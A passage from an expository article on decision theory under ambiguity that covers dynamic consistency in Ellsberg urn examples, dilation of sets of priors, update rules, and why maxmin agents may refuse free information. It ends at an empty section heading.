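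A **resolute** agent makes the first exchange and then refuses the second, as it planned. After it learns "not green", going back is worth 7/20 under its updated priors, even after the 0.05 fee, while staying is worth only 1/3. The agent violates consequentialism by keeping to its plan anyway.

| Agent | First exchange | Exchange back after "not green" | Payoff on red, blue, green | Worst-case value beforehand |
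|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | accepts | accepts | 0.85, −0.15, 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Sophisticated | declines | never arises | 1, 0, 1 | 0.50 |
| Resolute | accepts | declines | −0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.57 |

The resolute agent does best and the naive agent does worst when judged by the agent's own initial valuation. This comparison favours the resolute agent partly by construction, because it is the one that always acts on that valuation.

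### The charge of irrationality

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that none of these agents is rational, and that the mistake is in their original choices from the urn. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, which counts a choice as rational if the agent would not regret it after having the decision problem explained, without any new information. People who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone tend to feel embarrassed when they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an ambiguity-averse agent should feel the same way once it sees the consequences of its choices.

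The objection to the naive agent is straightforward, because it ends up with a bet that pays less in every state than one it could have kept. The sophisticated agent avoids this but may prefer not to receive free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider the defence that people often have good reason to limit their own future choices. A smoker may throw away cigarettes because he can't argue away an addiction, and a player in a game may commit to a move to influence an opponent. They reply that the ambiguity-averse agent is guarding against a way of valuing bets that it adopted to help it think about uncertainty. If that way of valuing bets works badly, they say, the agent should change it.

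Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the resolute agent lets sunk costs affect its choices. In the urn example, the agent bets on red or blue after hearing whether the ball is green. Beforehand, it may pay a fee to receive one unit if the ball is green. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on blue, which is worth 2/3 minus the fee. If it doesn't, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. The agent therefore pays any fee below 1/3. At a fee of 0.30, it pays and bets on blue after hearing "not green", while at 0.40 it declines and bets on red. In both cases it chooses between the same two bets with the same information, and its payoffs differ only by a fee it can't recover. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that economics teachers spend much effort training students out of this sort of reasoning.

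The example is less damaging than the sunk-cost label suggests. The fee doesn't influence the choice between red and blue, and an agent that had been given the prize on green for free would also choose blue. It chooses blue because its plan would have paid off on green. This choice still violates consequentialism, but it differs from the ordinary sunk-cost mistake of persisting with a bad project to justify money already spent. It is a mistake only if a rational agent must ignore payoffs it can no longer receive, which is disputed.

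Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so people have good reason to be wary. They are then just as wary of an experimenter's urn, where nobody can alter the odds. On this account, ambiguity aversion is sensible only against an opponent, so Ellsberg's choices are a mistake and give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. The published version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), keeps the main charge that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

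Several replies accept that the behaviour follows but deny that it is absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that the apparently unreasonable implications result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, the sophisticated agent must weigh the chance to adapt its bet against its interest in keeping to a plan, so it may refuse information even if it sees value in it. Nehring, replying in the same journal issue, goes further. He proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, and that robust choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. But he calls ambiguity aversion itself a semi-rational response that emerges when one insists on consistency anyway.

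Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, would instead require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect, because they find it compelling only there. "Red or green" has unknown odds, so their narrower condition allows the reversal in menu A. Epstein and Schneider also find the original preference for "blue or green" intuitive, and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They think the problem arises when an intuitive choice concerns more than the next piece of information, as in this example, where the announcement alone doesn't settle either bet. They see no such problem in the repeated settings common in macroeconomics and finance.

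The narrower condition explains why one might tolerate a reversal, but it doesn't protect a naive agent from the broker, whose trades all involve "red or green". Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument against naive choice therefore looks decisive. Their case against the sophisticated and resolute agents is weaker, because neither ends up with less in every state than it could have secured, and each gives up something that its critics value more than it does. Switching to a single prior would remove the conflict, but an agent certain that $b = 1/3$ is indifferent between the bets in menu A and has no reason to avoid the one that wins only half the time if the urn holds 45 blue balls.

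### Experiments with an announcement

In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) extended the three-colour urn to a dynamic setting to test whether people satisfy dynamic consistency or consequentialism. More subjects acted in line with consequentialism, and the difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Bleichrodt and colleagues found the same pattern in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* and take it as support for dropping dynamic consistency when modelling ambiguity-averse people.

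Most ambiguity-averse subjects thus resemble the naive or the sophisticated agent more than the resolute one. Comparing choices before and after an announcement can't show which of the two they resemble, because naive and sophisticated agents have the same preferences at each stage and differ only in whether they foresee that those preferences will change. It therefore remains unclear whether a broker could profit from these subjects.

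The experiments also provide only weak evidence on the charge of irrationality. Dominiak and colleagues found that violators were less confident, which might reflect the embarrassment that Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect. But this was true for violations of either condition, so it doesn't favour one over the other. A more direct test would be to explain the broker's trades to subjects and then let them choose again.

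## Dilation, when every possible observation widens uncertainty

In the urn example, a fully updating agent that hears "not green" becomes less certain about red, whose probability goes from exactly 1/3 to a range, but hearing "green" would have ruled red out. With some sets of priors, however, the agent becomes less certain whatever it observes, which statisticians call dilation.

Write $\underline{p}(A)$ and $\overline{p}(A)$ for the lowest and highest probability that any prior in the set gives to an event $A$, and $\underline{p}(A \mid B)$ and $\overline{p}(A \mid B)$ for the same bounds once the agent has updated on $B$. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, define strict dilation in a way that, for finitely many possible observations, requires

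$$\underline{p}(A \mid B) < \underline{p}(A) \le \overline{p}(A) < \overline{p}(A \mid B) \quad \text{for every possible observation } B.$$

The bounds after the observation depend on the updating rule, so the same set of priors can dilate under one rule but not under another. The best-known cases of dilation involve full Bayesian updating.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, the results might always match or always differ. This case comes from a 1991 book by Peter Walley, and *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld, 2023) gives its joint distribution as a table. Let $r$ be the probability that both tosses land heads. Because each toss is fair, every row and column must add up to 1/2, so $r$ determines the other three entries.

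| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | $r$ | $1/2 - r$ |
| First toss tails | $1/2 - r$ | $r$ |

The agent's set contains one prior for each $r$ between 0 and 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(H_2 \mid H_1) = \frac{r}{1/2} = 2r, \qquad p(H_2 \mid T_1) = \frac{1/2 - r}{1/2} = 1 - 2r.$$

Before the first toss, every prior gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. Afterwards the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first toss landed heads or tails.

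The two conditional probabilities always add up to one, so every prior gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2 before the first toss is observed. If heads on the first toss makes heads on the second unlikely, then tails on the first makes it likely, and the two effects cancel. The same kind of cancellation gave "blue or green" known odds in the urn. In both examples, the agent loses the cancellation when it learns which case it is in.

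### Which sets of priors dilate

Whether a set dilates depends on how its members relate the event to the observation. For a prior $q$, let

$$d_q(A, B) = q(A \cap B) - q(A)\,q(B).$$

This is positive if $B$ makes $A$ more likely, negative if $B$ makes it less likely, and zero if the two are independent. In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave conditions for dilation in terms of such dependence. A set strictly dilates $A$ if, for every possible observation $B$:

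- at least one of the priors that give $A$ its lowest probability has $d_q(A,B) < 0$, and
- at least one of the priors that give $A$ its highest probability has $d_q(A,B) > 0$.

Updating on $B$ then takes one prior below the old lower bound and another above the old upper bound.

Strict dilation also requires the set to contain a prior under which $A$ and $B$ are independent. The prior that produces the new lower bound must have a negative $d_q$, and the one that produces the new upper bound must have a positive $d_q$. A convex set contains every mixture of those two priors. Since $d_q$ changes continuously as the mixture shifts from one to the other, some mixture has $d_q = 0$.

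If every prior gives $A$ the same probability and there are only two possible observations, $A$ strictly dilates if and only if the set contains priors with negative $d_q$ and priors with positive $d_q$. For the two tosses, $d_q = r - \tfrac{1}{4}$, which can have either sign. In the urn, "not green" makes red more likely under every prior, so red doesn't dilate.

Dilation is therefore easy to produce by combining any event of known probability with an observation that might count for or against it. But it can be slight. If the agent knew that $r$ was between 0.24 and 0.26, the probability of heads on the second toss would go from 1/2 to an interval from 0.48 to 0.52. In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measure the degree of dilation in several models. They also find that dilation can appear asymptotically in some robust Bayesian models, in which a statistician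 replaces one prior with a range of similar ones, so it isn't confined to single observations.

Bayesians often answer worries about the choice of prior by citing theorems that show different priors converging as evidence accumulates. Many authors present dilation as the opposite of this convergence, but Stewart and Nielsen question that contrast in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*.

### Whether maximum likelihood avoids dilation

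In Walley's example, every prior assigns heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, so a maximum-likelihood agent keeps all the priors and its beliefs dilate exactly as they would under full updating. The result differs in three other cases.

Suppose first that the agent knows only that the second toss is fair. After seeing the first toss, a maximum-likelihood agent keeps only the priors that made the result certain. Under those priors the two tosses are independent, so the probability of heads on the second toss stays at 1/2.

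Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, use an example with four states, whose probabilities are

$$\left(\tfrac{\eta}{2},\ \tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{1-\eta}{2}\right), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The agent learns whether the true state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Before it learns this, the probability that the true state is 2 or 3 is exactly 1/2.

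The last case is an old puzzle about three prisoners, A, B and C. One of them, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name either B or C as a prisoner who will die. If A will live, the guard can name either one, and names B with unknown probability $\delta$. Once he names B, A's chance of living is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which is between 0 and 1/2.

| Case | Event | Before | Full updating, after either observation | Maximum likelihood, after either observation |
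|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fair tosses | second toss heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| First coin unknown, second fair | second toss heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Four states | state 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Three prisoners | A lives | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last two rows, maximum likelihood prevents dilation, but the result is worse because whichever name the guard gives, the agent thinks A is more likely to live. When the guard names B, the agent assumes that he would always have named B if he could, and when he names C, it assumes the same about C. As Gong and Meng point out for Dempster's rule, which gives the same answer here, these assumptions can't both be true.

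Gong and Meng call this sure loss, meaning that every possible observation moves the whole probability interval in the same direction. Before the guard answers, someone who bets on these probabilities will pay 0.65 for a ticket that pays 1 if A dies, because its expected value is 2/3. After the answer, they will pay 0.49 for a ticket that pays 1 if A lives. The two tickets cost 1.14 together and always return exactly 1. Full updating can't cause this, because each prior's conditional probabilities average to its original probability.

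Beissner and Zierhut nevertheless defend maximum likelihood, arguing that new information should not create new ambiguity. They formalise this as ambiguity containment, which roughly means that ambiguity about some states must not spread to others whose probabilities the agent knew. Maximum likelihood is the only rule consistent with Bayes' law that guarantees containment for every information schedule. But in their own example, it lowers the probability of "state 2 or 3" from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever the agent learns. The condition also imposes no restriction in Walley's example, where the ambiguity can't be divided into independent parts, so a rule can satisfy it and still dilate.

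### Intervals that always narrow

Caprio and Seidenfeld use the term constriction for the opposite of dilation, where every possible observation makes the agent more certain. They show that full updating can't produce constriction when there are finitely many possible observations or when the event's possible probabilities form a closed set. In the finite case, take a prior that gives $A$ its lowest probability. Its conditional probabilities for $A$ average out to that value, so at least one observation leaves its probability for $A$ no higher than before and therefore can't raise the lower bound.

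The one exception requires infinitely many possible observations and an open interval, such as all the probabilities strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Each observation can then leave the agent with one exact probability inside the interval, but some of these probabilities are arbitrarily close to 0.4 or 0.6. The exception doesn't apply to a maxmin agent because its set of probabilities is closed.

Other procedures do constrict uncertainty. People who repeatedly average their opinions with those of a group can reach a consensus inside the original range. An agent can also deliberately forget a dilating observation, which undoes the update.

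Gong and Meng discuss a case from the statistician Andrew Gelman. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. The agent has no idea who will win, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the boxer wins. A witness to both events then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under the Dempster-Shafer rule, the boxer's probability of winning becomes exactly 1/2, whether the witness reports this or the opposite. Gong and Meng find this as unsettling as dilation. If every possible report would rule out the other probabilities, the agent could have ruled them out before hearing one.

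They also compare Dempster-Shafer with the geometric rule, the naive Bayes rule that Asano and Kojima studied. For belief functions and an observation with two outcomes, each with a positive lower probability, an event that dilates under one rule must constrict under the other. The agent's choice of rule alone can thus determine whether information creates or removes ambiguity.

### The dispute about imprecise belief

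The boxing case also illustrates what philosophers disagree about. After the witness's report, "heads" and "the boxer won" are true or false together, so they must have the same probability. Under full updating, that probability ranges from 0 to 1. The agent no longer has an exact probability for the coin because it knows nothing about the fight.

Roger White and others think such cases refute imprecise belief. The witness's report seems to contain no information about how the coin landed, and the agent knows in advance that either report would have the same effect. If the agent knows it will soon have good reason to hold no opinion about the coin, it is hard to see why it should assign probability 1/2 now.

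James Joyce, and also Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler, reply that dilation reflects an unknown relation between the evidence and the event. This is easiest to check if we add that the coin and the fight don't influence each other. Let $\pi$ be the boxer's chance of winning, and call it a match if the coin lands heads and the boxer wins, or if it lands tails and the wrestler wins. A match has probability 1/2 for every $\pi$, and

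$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = \pi.$$

The coin is independent of the fight, but it isn't independent of the match unless $\pi$ is exactly 1/2. A match is evidence for heads if the boxer is the better fighter and for tails if the wrestler is, so the report bears on the coin, but the agent doesn't know in which direction. A maximum-likelihood agent would be in the same position, since every prior gives a match the same probability.

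Dilation looks quite natural in a medical example from Gong and Meng. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, take part in a trial that randomly gives one of them treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2. Once we learn who received which treatment, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because we have no idea which treatment is better. The 1/2 came from the randomisation and not from any knowledge of the treatments, so it would be odd to insist on it after learning the assignment, as if we had evidence that the treatments were equally good.

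Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, try to address dilation by giving the agent confidences about its priors. They distinguish between two events being independent and an agent's confidence in one staying the same when it learns of the other. In Walley's example, if the agent spread its confidence evenly over the values of $r$, its average probability of heads on the second toss would still be 1/2 after either result. But an agent that acts on this average is using a single prior again, so this approach removes dilation mainly by giving up the ambiguity that caused it.

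### What dilation costs an agent that must act

The reply to White explains why the agent's beliefs widen, but it doesn't show that a maxmin agent will act sensibly on them. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2007) accept that dilation like Walley's can be quite reasonable, but show that it interacts badly with decisions based on the worst case.

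In their example, an agent must predict whether a variable $Y$ is 0 or 1, and loses one unit if wrong. It knows that $Y = 1$ has probability 2/3. Before predicting, it observes another variable, $X$, whose relation to $Y$ is completely unknown. The best plan beforehand is to predict 1 whatever $X$ turns out to be, with an expected loss of 1/3. Once the agent observes either value of $X$, however, the probability that $Y = 1$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing at random then minimizes the worst-case expected loss, which is 1/2.

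Under every prior in the set, random guessing is worse before $X$ is observed (1/2 versus 1/3). So the agent can't defend the switch as caution about which prior is correct. It could do better by ignoring $X$, which is in effect what it originally planned to do.

Dilation can also cost a naive agent money for certain. In Walley's example, a ticket that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads is worth 1/2 at first, so a maxmin agent will buy it for 0.45. After the first toss, the ticket's worst-case value is 0 whatever the result, so the agent will sell it for 0.05, losing 0.40 in every state. Gong and Meng's definition of sure loss doesn't cover this, because the new probability interval still contains 1/2. The loss comes from dilation together with the maxmin rule, which evaluates the ticket using $r = 0$ if the first toss lands heads and $r = 1/2$ if it lands tails. A sophisticated agent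 would foresee this and might pay to avoid seeing the first toss. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

A different decision rule can prevent the loss without changing the beliefs. Under a rule proposed by the economist Truman Bewley, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior. If the agent also keeps what it has unless it prefers something else by this rule, it won't sell the ticket for 0.05, because the sale is a bad deal under most priors. Beissner and Zierhut show that, unlike maxmin agents, agents with such preferences are dynamically consistent if they update fully.

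Dilation can still make market outcomes inefficient. Beissner and Zierhut's four-state example has one trader with the ambiguous priors above and another who gives every state probability 1/4. At first they agree on the probabilities of states 2 and 3, which fixes the relative prices of goods delivered in those states. After either observation, the first trader's probabilities dilate, and many different prices can clear the market. Trading at some of these prices can leave both traders worse off, by their initial preferences, than another feasible allocation would have. Bewley's assumption that people keep what they have unless they find something better rules this out, but not everyone accepts that assumption as a requirement of rationality.

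So the reply to White successfully defends imprecise belief but does not solve the practical problem for maxmin agents. These agents need some way of remembering, after the first toss, that the same $r$ applies to both results.

### An experiment with unreliable signals

We can use the urn with 30 red balls to build a signal that dilates. Someone tosses a fair coin and then draws balls from the urn, putting back any red ones, until he draws a blue or green ball. If it is blue, he reports how the coin landed, and if it is green, he reports the opposite. The urn holds 15 to 45 blue balls among the 60 that aren't red, so he tells the truth with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. After either report, the probability of heads also lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

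A maxmin agent therefore lowers its value for a bet on heads from 1/2 to 1/4, whatever it hears. An ambiguity-seeking agent that judges bets by their best case raises the value to 3/4. Maximum-likelihood updating makes no difference, because each report has probability 1/2 under every prior.

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested such a design in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*. Subjects bet on an urn with known odds and received a message about it whose truth depended on a draw from an Ellsberg urn. If their beliefs dilated, ambiguity-averse subjects should have valued their bets less after the message, and ambiguity-seeking subjects more. The ambiguity-seeking subjects did raise their valuations substantially, but the ambiguity-averse subjects didn't change theirs. Subjects also reacted considerably to messages when they bet on ambiguous urns, so they weren't just inattentive.

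The result for ambiguity-averse subjects counts against the combination of dilation and maxmin choice, but it doesn't show which part is wrong. The subjects may have ignored a message that they couldn't interpret, as Grünwald and Halpern's agent planned to do beforehand. Or their beliefs may have dilated, but they kept their original valuation. The rise among ambiguity-seeking subjects is what dilation predicts, so the results don't show that people's beliefs never dilate.

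Beissner and Zierhut consider the experiment at best consistent with maximum-likelihood updating. That reading is doubtful if the known urn gives even odds, because a maximum-likelihood agent would then keep every prior, as with the coin. Other experiments suggest that full updating is fairly common. According to Beissner and Zierhut, Cohen and colleagues classified about 55% of their subjects as full Bayesian updaters and 29% as maximum-likelihood updaters. In a 2021 study of a simulated asset market, Ngangoué found that 54% of subjects behaved consistently with full updating and another 35% with maximum-likelihood updating. If so many people update fully, the unchanged valuations in Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment need another explanation. Perhaps people treat a message of unknown reliability differently from an event they observe themselves.

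## Why an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information

An agent that foresees that a piece of news would change its mind has a reason to avoid it. An expected-utility agent never has this reason under the conditions of a theorem in I. J. Good's *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) ask which decision rules for sets of priors preserve Good's result, and maxmin is not one of them.

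### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent with a single prior $p$ must choose one of the acts $f_1, \dots, f_n$, with payoffs in units of utility. Before choosing, it can learn which of the events $O_1, \dots, O_m$ is true, and exactly one of them is. Good proved that

$$\sum_k p(O_k)\,\max_j E_p[f_j \mid O_k] \;\ge\; \max_j E_p[f_j].$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the act that looks best. The right side is the expected utility of choosing now.

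For the proof, let $f^*$ be the act the agent would choose without learning anything. It can still choose $f^*$ after any observation, so the best act at that point is at least as good:

$$\max_j E_p[f_j \mid O_k] \ge E_p[f^* \mid O_k] \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Multiplying each line by $p(O_k)$ and summing gives the theorem, because the conditional values of $f^*$ average to its current value. Learning is strictly better if some observation would lead the agent to an act better than $f^*$.

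Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so it is worth 1 to an agent that doesn't know which urn the coin selected. An agent that finds out before deciding will bet only if it is the black urn, and this plan is worth 1.5. The agent may still learn that the coin selected the white urn and end up with nothing, but the theorem only concerns what it should expect beforehand.

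The proof needs three assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after the observation.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.
- The observation is free, which means that it leaves the available acts and the utility of every outcome unchanged.

Each can fail, even for an agent with one prior. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts an example from Bradley and Steele in which someone wants to read a crime novel for the suspense and reasonably declines to find out first who the villain is. Schwarz counts this as a counterexample, but Bradley and Steele had already argued that such information isn't free in Good's sense, because reading the novel knowing the villain is a different and less enjoyable act. On updating, Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating in a way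 other than the one assumed, there are situations in which maximising expected utility requires it to reject free information. A maxmin agent violates the first assumption, and can refuse information even if the other two hold.

### Where the proof fails for a maxmin agent

An ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information even though Good's inequality holds for each prior in its set. Bradley and Steele explain why by treating the set as a committee whose members have one prior each. Each member would want to learn if she could make the later choice herself. But the committee will make that choice by its own rule, and she may expect it to choose badly.

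Let $g_k$ be the act that a sophisticated maxmin agent expects to choose after observing $O_k$. It compares

$$\min_{p \in P} \sum_k p(O_k)\,E_p[g_k \mid O_k] \quad \text{(learning)} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \max_j \min_{p \in P} E_p[f_j] \quad \text{(not learning)}.$$

The proof would still work if $g_k$ were at least as good as $f^*$ under every prior after every observation. The later self guarantees only that $g_k$ has the higher worst case, and the worst case after one observation may come from a different prior than the worst case after another. The minimum of a sum is not the sum of the minima. For any act $f$,

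$$\min_{p \in P} \sum_k p(O_k)\,E_p[f \mid O_k] \;\ge\; \min_{q \in P} \sum_k q(O_k) \min_{p \in P} E_p[f \mid O_k],$$

and the left side can be much larger. For "blue or green" in the urn with 30 red balls, the left side is 2/3. On the right, the bet is worth 1 after "green" and 1/3 after "not green". The highest probability of "not green" is 5/6, so the total is

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6} \cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

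A resolute agent, one that can count on itself to carry out its plan, has no reason to refuse free information. It can plan to choose $f^*$ whatever it observes, so its best plan with the observation is worth at least as much as choosing $f^*$ without it.

### The price of not being told

In menu A, a sophisticated agent that uses full updating knows that if it hears the announcement, it will end up with the payoffs of "red or green" instead of those of "blue or green". Before the announcement, it values the first at 1/2 and the second at 2/3, so it will pay up to 1/6 to avoid hearing it.

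The price depends on the update rule and the menu.

| Update rule | Menu | Bet without the announcement | Bet after "not green" | Highest price for not being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | A | "blue or green", worth 2/3 | "red or green", worth 1/2 beforehand | 1/6 |
| Full Bayesian | B | "red", worth 1/3 | "red", worth 1/3 beforehand | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | A | "blue or green", worth 2/3 | "blue or green", worth 2/3 beforehand | 0 |
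| Maximum likelihood | B | "red", worth 1/3 | "blue", worth 1/6 beforehand | 1/6 |

The agent would welcome some information. If someone offered to tell it the exact colour before it chose from menu A, it could always pick a winning bet, so the offer would be worth 1/3 to it. It also recognises that the announcement would help under some priors. If the urn holds 15 blue balls, "red or green" wins 75 times in 90, and the announcement would push the agent to switch to that better bet. The agent refuses the announcement because it gives priority to the urn with 45 blue balls, where the same switch lowers its chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2.

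When an observation dilates the agent's beliefs, staying ignorant can have a higher expected value under every prior. Suppose that the two urns still hold ten marbles each and ten of each colour in total, but the agent doesn't know how the colours are divided between them. Black has probability 1/2 under every prior, so the bet that pays 3 or loses 1 is still worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anywhere from −1 to 3. A maxmin agent then declines the bet, whichever urn it is. Learning is therefore worth 0 under every prior, and the agent will pay any fee below 1 to avoid it.

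A committee member who thinks all the black marbles are in the first urn would bet on that urn and decline the other, which she values at 1.5. Another member would do the reverse. Each would want the committee to learn if she were in charge, but both know that it will decline either way. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) gives a similar decision problem and also shows that agents with sets of priors may in effect pay to avoid free evidence.

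Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how such a fee could be worthwhile, since a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence. But ignoring it means taking the bet after learning the urn, when the bet's worst expected value is −1. A maxmin agent that satisfies consequentialism won't do that, even in cases where ignoring the data can provably be the best worst-case policy. Since it will refuse the bet later, paying the fee is the better of its two options. Bradley and Steele compare sophisticated choice to that of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he would otherwise jump overboard when he heard the sirens. The comparison supports paying, but it likens the agent's later self to a man driven mad, when the agent has only learned which urn a coin selected.

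### When there is nothing left to decide

So far the agent refuses information because it distrusts its later choice. Suppose instead that it already holds "blue or green" and can't exchange it. The announcement can no longer affect what the agent does, so the sophisticated agent described above has no reason to avoid it.

Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, describes an agent that would still rather not know. This agent evaluates a bet backwards through the announcement it expects. It first finds the bet's worst expected value after each possible announcement, then takes the worst average of those values:

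$$V(\pi, f) = \min_{q \in P} \sum_{O \in \pi} q(O) \min_{p \in P} E_p[f \mid O],$$

where $\pi$ is the set of possible announcements. This is the right side of the earlier inequality, so "blue or green" is worth only 4/9 to an agent that expects to hear whether the ball is green. It would pay up to 2/9 to avoid the announcement, even though it has no decision to make. In Li's version of the urn, which allows any number of blue balls from 0 to 60, the value drops from 2/3 to 0.

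This agent assumes that bad news will be both as damaging and as likely as possible. In the urn, "not green" is most damaging if there are 15 blue balls, but most likely if there are 45.

Despite this, the agent never abandons a plan. "Red or green" is worth 1/2 with or without the announcement, while "blue or green" is worth 4/9 to an agent that expects the announcement. The agent therefore prefers "red or green" from the start, and it makes the same choice after hearing "not green". It satisfies consequentialism and dynamic consistency but violates reduction, because the value it gives a bet depends on the stages in which it learns the outcome. In menu A, it will also pay 1/6 to avoid the announcement, so its choice there is the same as that of the agent that distrusts itself. One can tell the two apart by offering the announcement to an agent that holds one bet and cannot switch.

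An agent with maxmin preferences and full updating never gains from partial information about a fixed bet $f$. Let $p^*$ be the prior that gives $f$ its lowest value. Using $p^*$ in both places in the formula gives $E_{p^*}[f]$, and the two minimisations cannot raise that value. Li characterises the aversion more generally through a condition called event complementarity. Suppose that after learning $E$, the agent would be indifferent between $f$ and a sure payoff $x$. Then beforehand it must like $f$ at least as much as the act that pays $x$ on $E$ and the same as $f$ elsewhere. In the urn, replacing the payoffs of "blue or green" on red and blue with a sure 1/3 lowers the bet's value from 2/3 to 4/9, because it removes the hedge between blue and green.

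Li proves that, within this backward-looking family of preferences, event complementarity holds if and only if the agent is averse to partial information. Not every model of ambiguity aversion satisfies event complementarity for all acts. Multiplier preferences, a model popular in macroeconomics, obey Savage's sure-thing principle, so an agent with these preferences is indifferent to partial information.

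Li acknowledges that the model's most substantial assumption conflicts with Ellsberg's choices, which are the usual reason for modelling ambiguity aversion. The assumption is that an agent expecting the announcement must rank "red or green" against "blue or green" the same way as "red" against "blue". The 4/9 is also hard to defend as caution about the urn, since no single number of blue balls produces it. It makes more sense if the agent allows the chance of the news and its meaning to vary separately.

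Li cites cases of people avoiding information, including a study in which 40% of adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer refused the results of a genetic test. Such cases fit the model, but people may also refuse because of anticipatory feelings such as dread, as other economists have proposed. The refusals alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether another decision rule would help

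The difficulty extends beyond maxmin. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of the independence condition leads to information-averse choices. For lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$, independence requires that an agent prefer $A$ to $B$ exactly when it prefers "$A$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C$" to "$B$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C$".

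Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$, but prefers a mixture that gives $B$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise to the same mixture with $A$ in place of $B$. It can choose between the two mixtures now, or first learn whether the event of probability $p$ has happened and, if so, choose between $A$ and $B$. If it waits to learn, it will choose $A$ when the event happens, which gives it the mixture it likes less. A sophisticated agent foresees this and pays to choose now. Menu A has the same structure, with red as $A$, blue as $B$ and the prize on green as $C$, except that the probability of "not green" is unknown.

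Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, observes that this defence of independence is made for a setting where all lotteries are comparable and a mixture of two lotteries is just the lottery one gets by multiplying out the probabilities. Bradley and Steele reject the first condition. Li's agent rejects the second and is still averse to information.

Bradley and Steele keep full updating and sophisticated choice but let the agent leave some options unranked. Under the non-dominated-set rule, also called maximality, an agent may choose any option unless another has a higher expected utility under every prior. In the example with the unknown marbles, the rule permits both betting and declining once the agent knows the urn, so the agent can't predict its choice. Under the prior that puts all the black marbles in the first urn, learning could be worth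 −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on those later choices. Paying not to learn is worth 1 minus the fee. Bradley and Steele count one option as better than another under a prior only if its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. Neither option meets that standard here, so the agent may either learn or pay not to.

Bradley and Steele then prove that this rule never forbids learning. For any prior in the set, the act that is best under that prior after each observation can't be dominated, so the later self might choose it. The possible values of learning under that prior therefore include the one in Good's theorem, which is at least as high as the value of not learning. The same holds for the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which permits only options that are best under at least one prior. Bradley and Steele conclude that rationality should require only that an agent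 never be obliged to avoid free evidence. They argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors does better.

This is a much weaker guarantee than Good's. In the marble example, the non-dominated-set rule permits the agent to pay any fee below 1.5 to avoid the information, although the bet is only worth 1. At a fee of 1.40, an agent that pays and then bets expects to lose 0.40 under every prior, while one that listens and then declines the bet loses nothing. The rule permits the payment because the agent can't rule out that it would bet on the wrong urn after listening. So an agent with incomplete preferences is no longer required to avoid information, but it may still do so because it distrusts its later choices.

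### An experiment with a bonus for being informed

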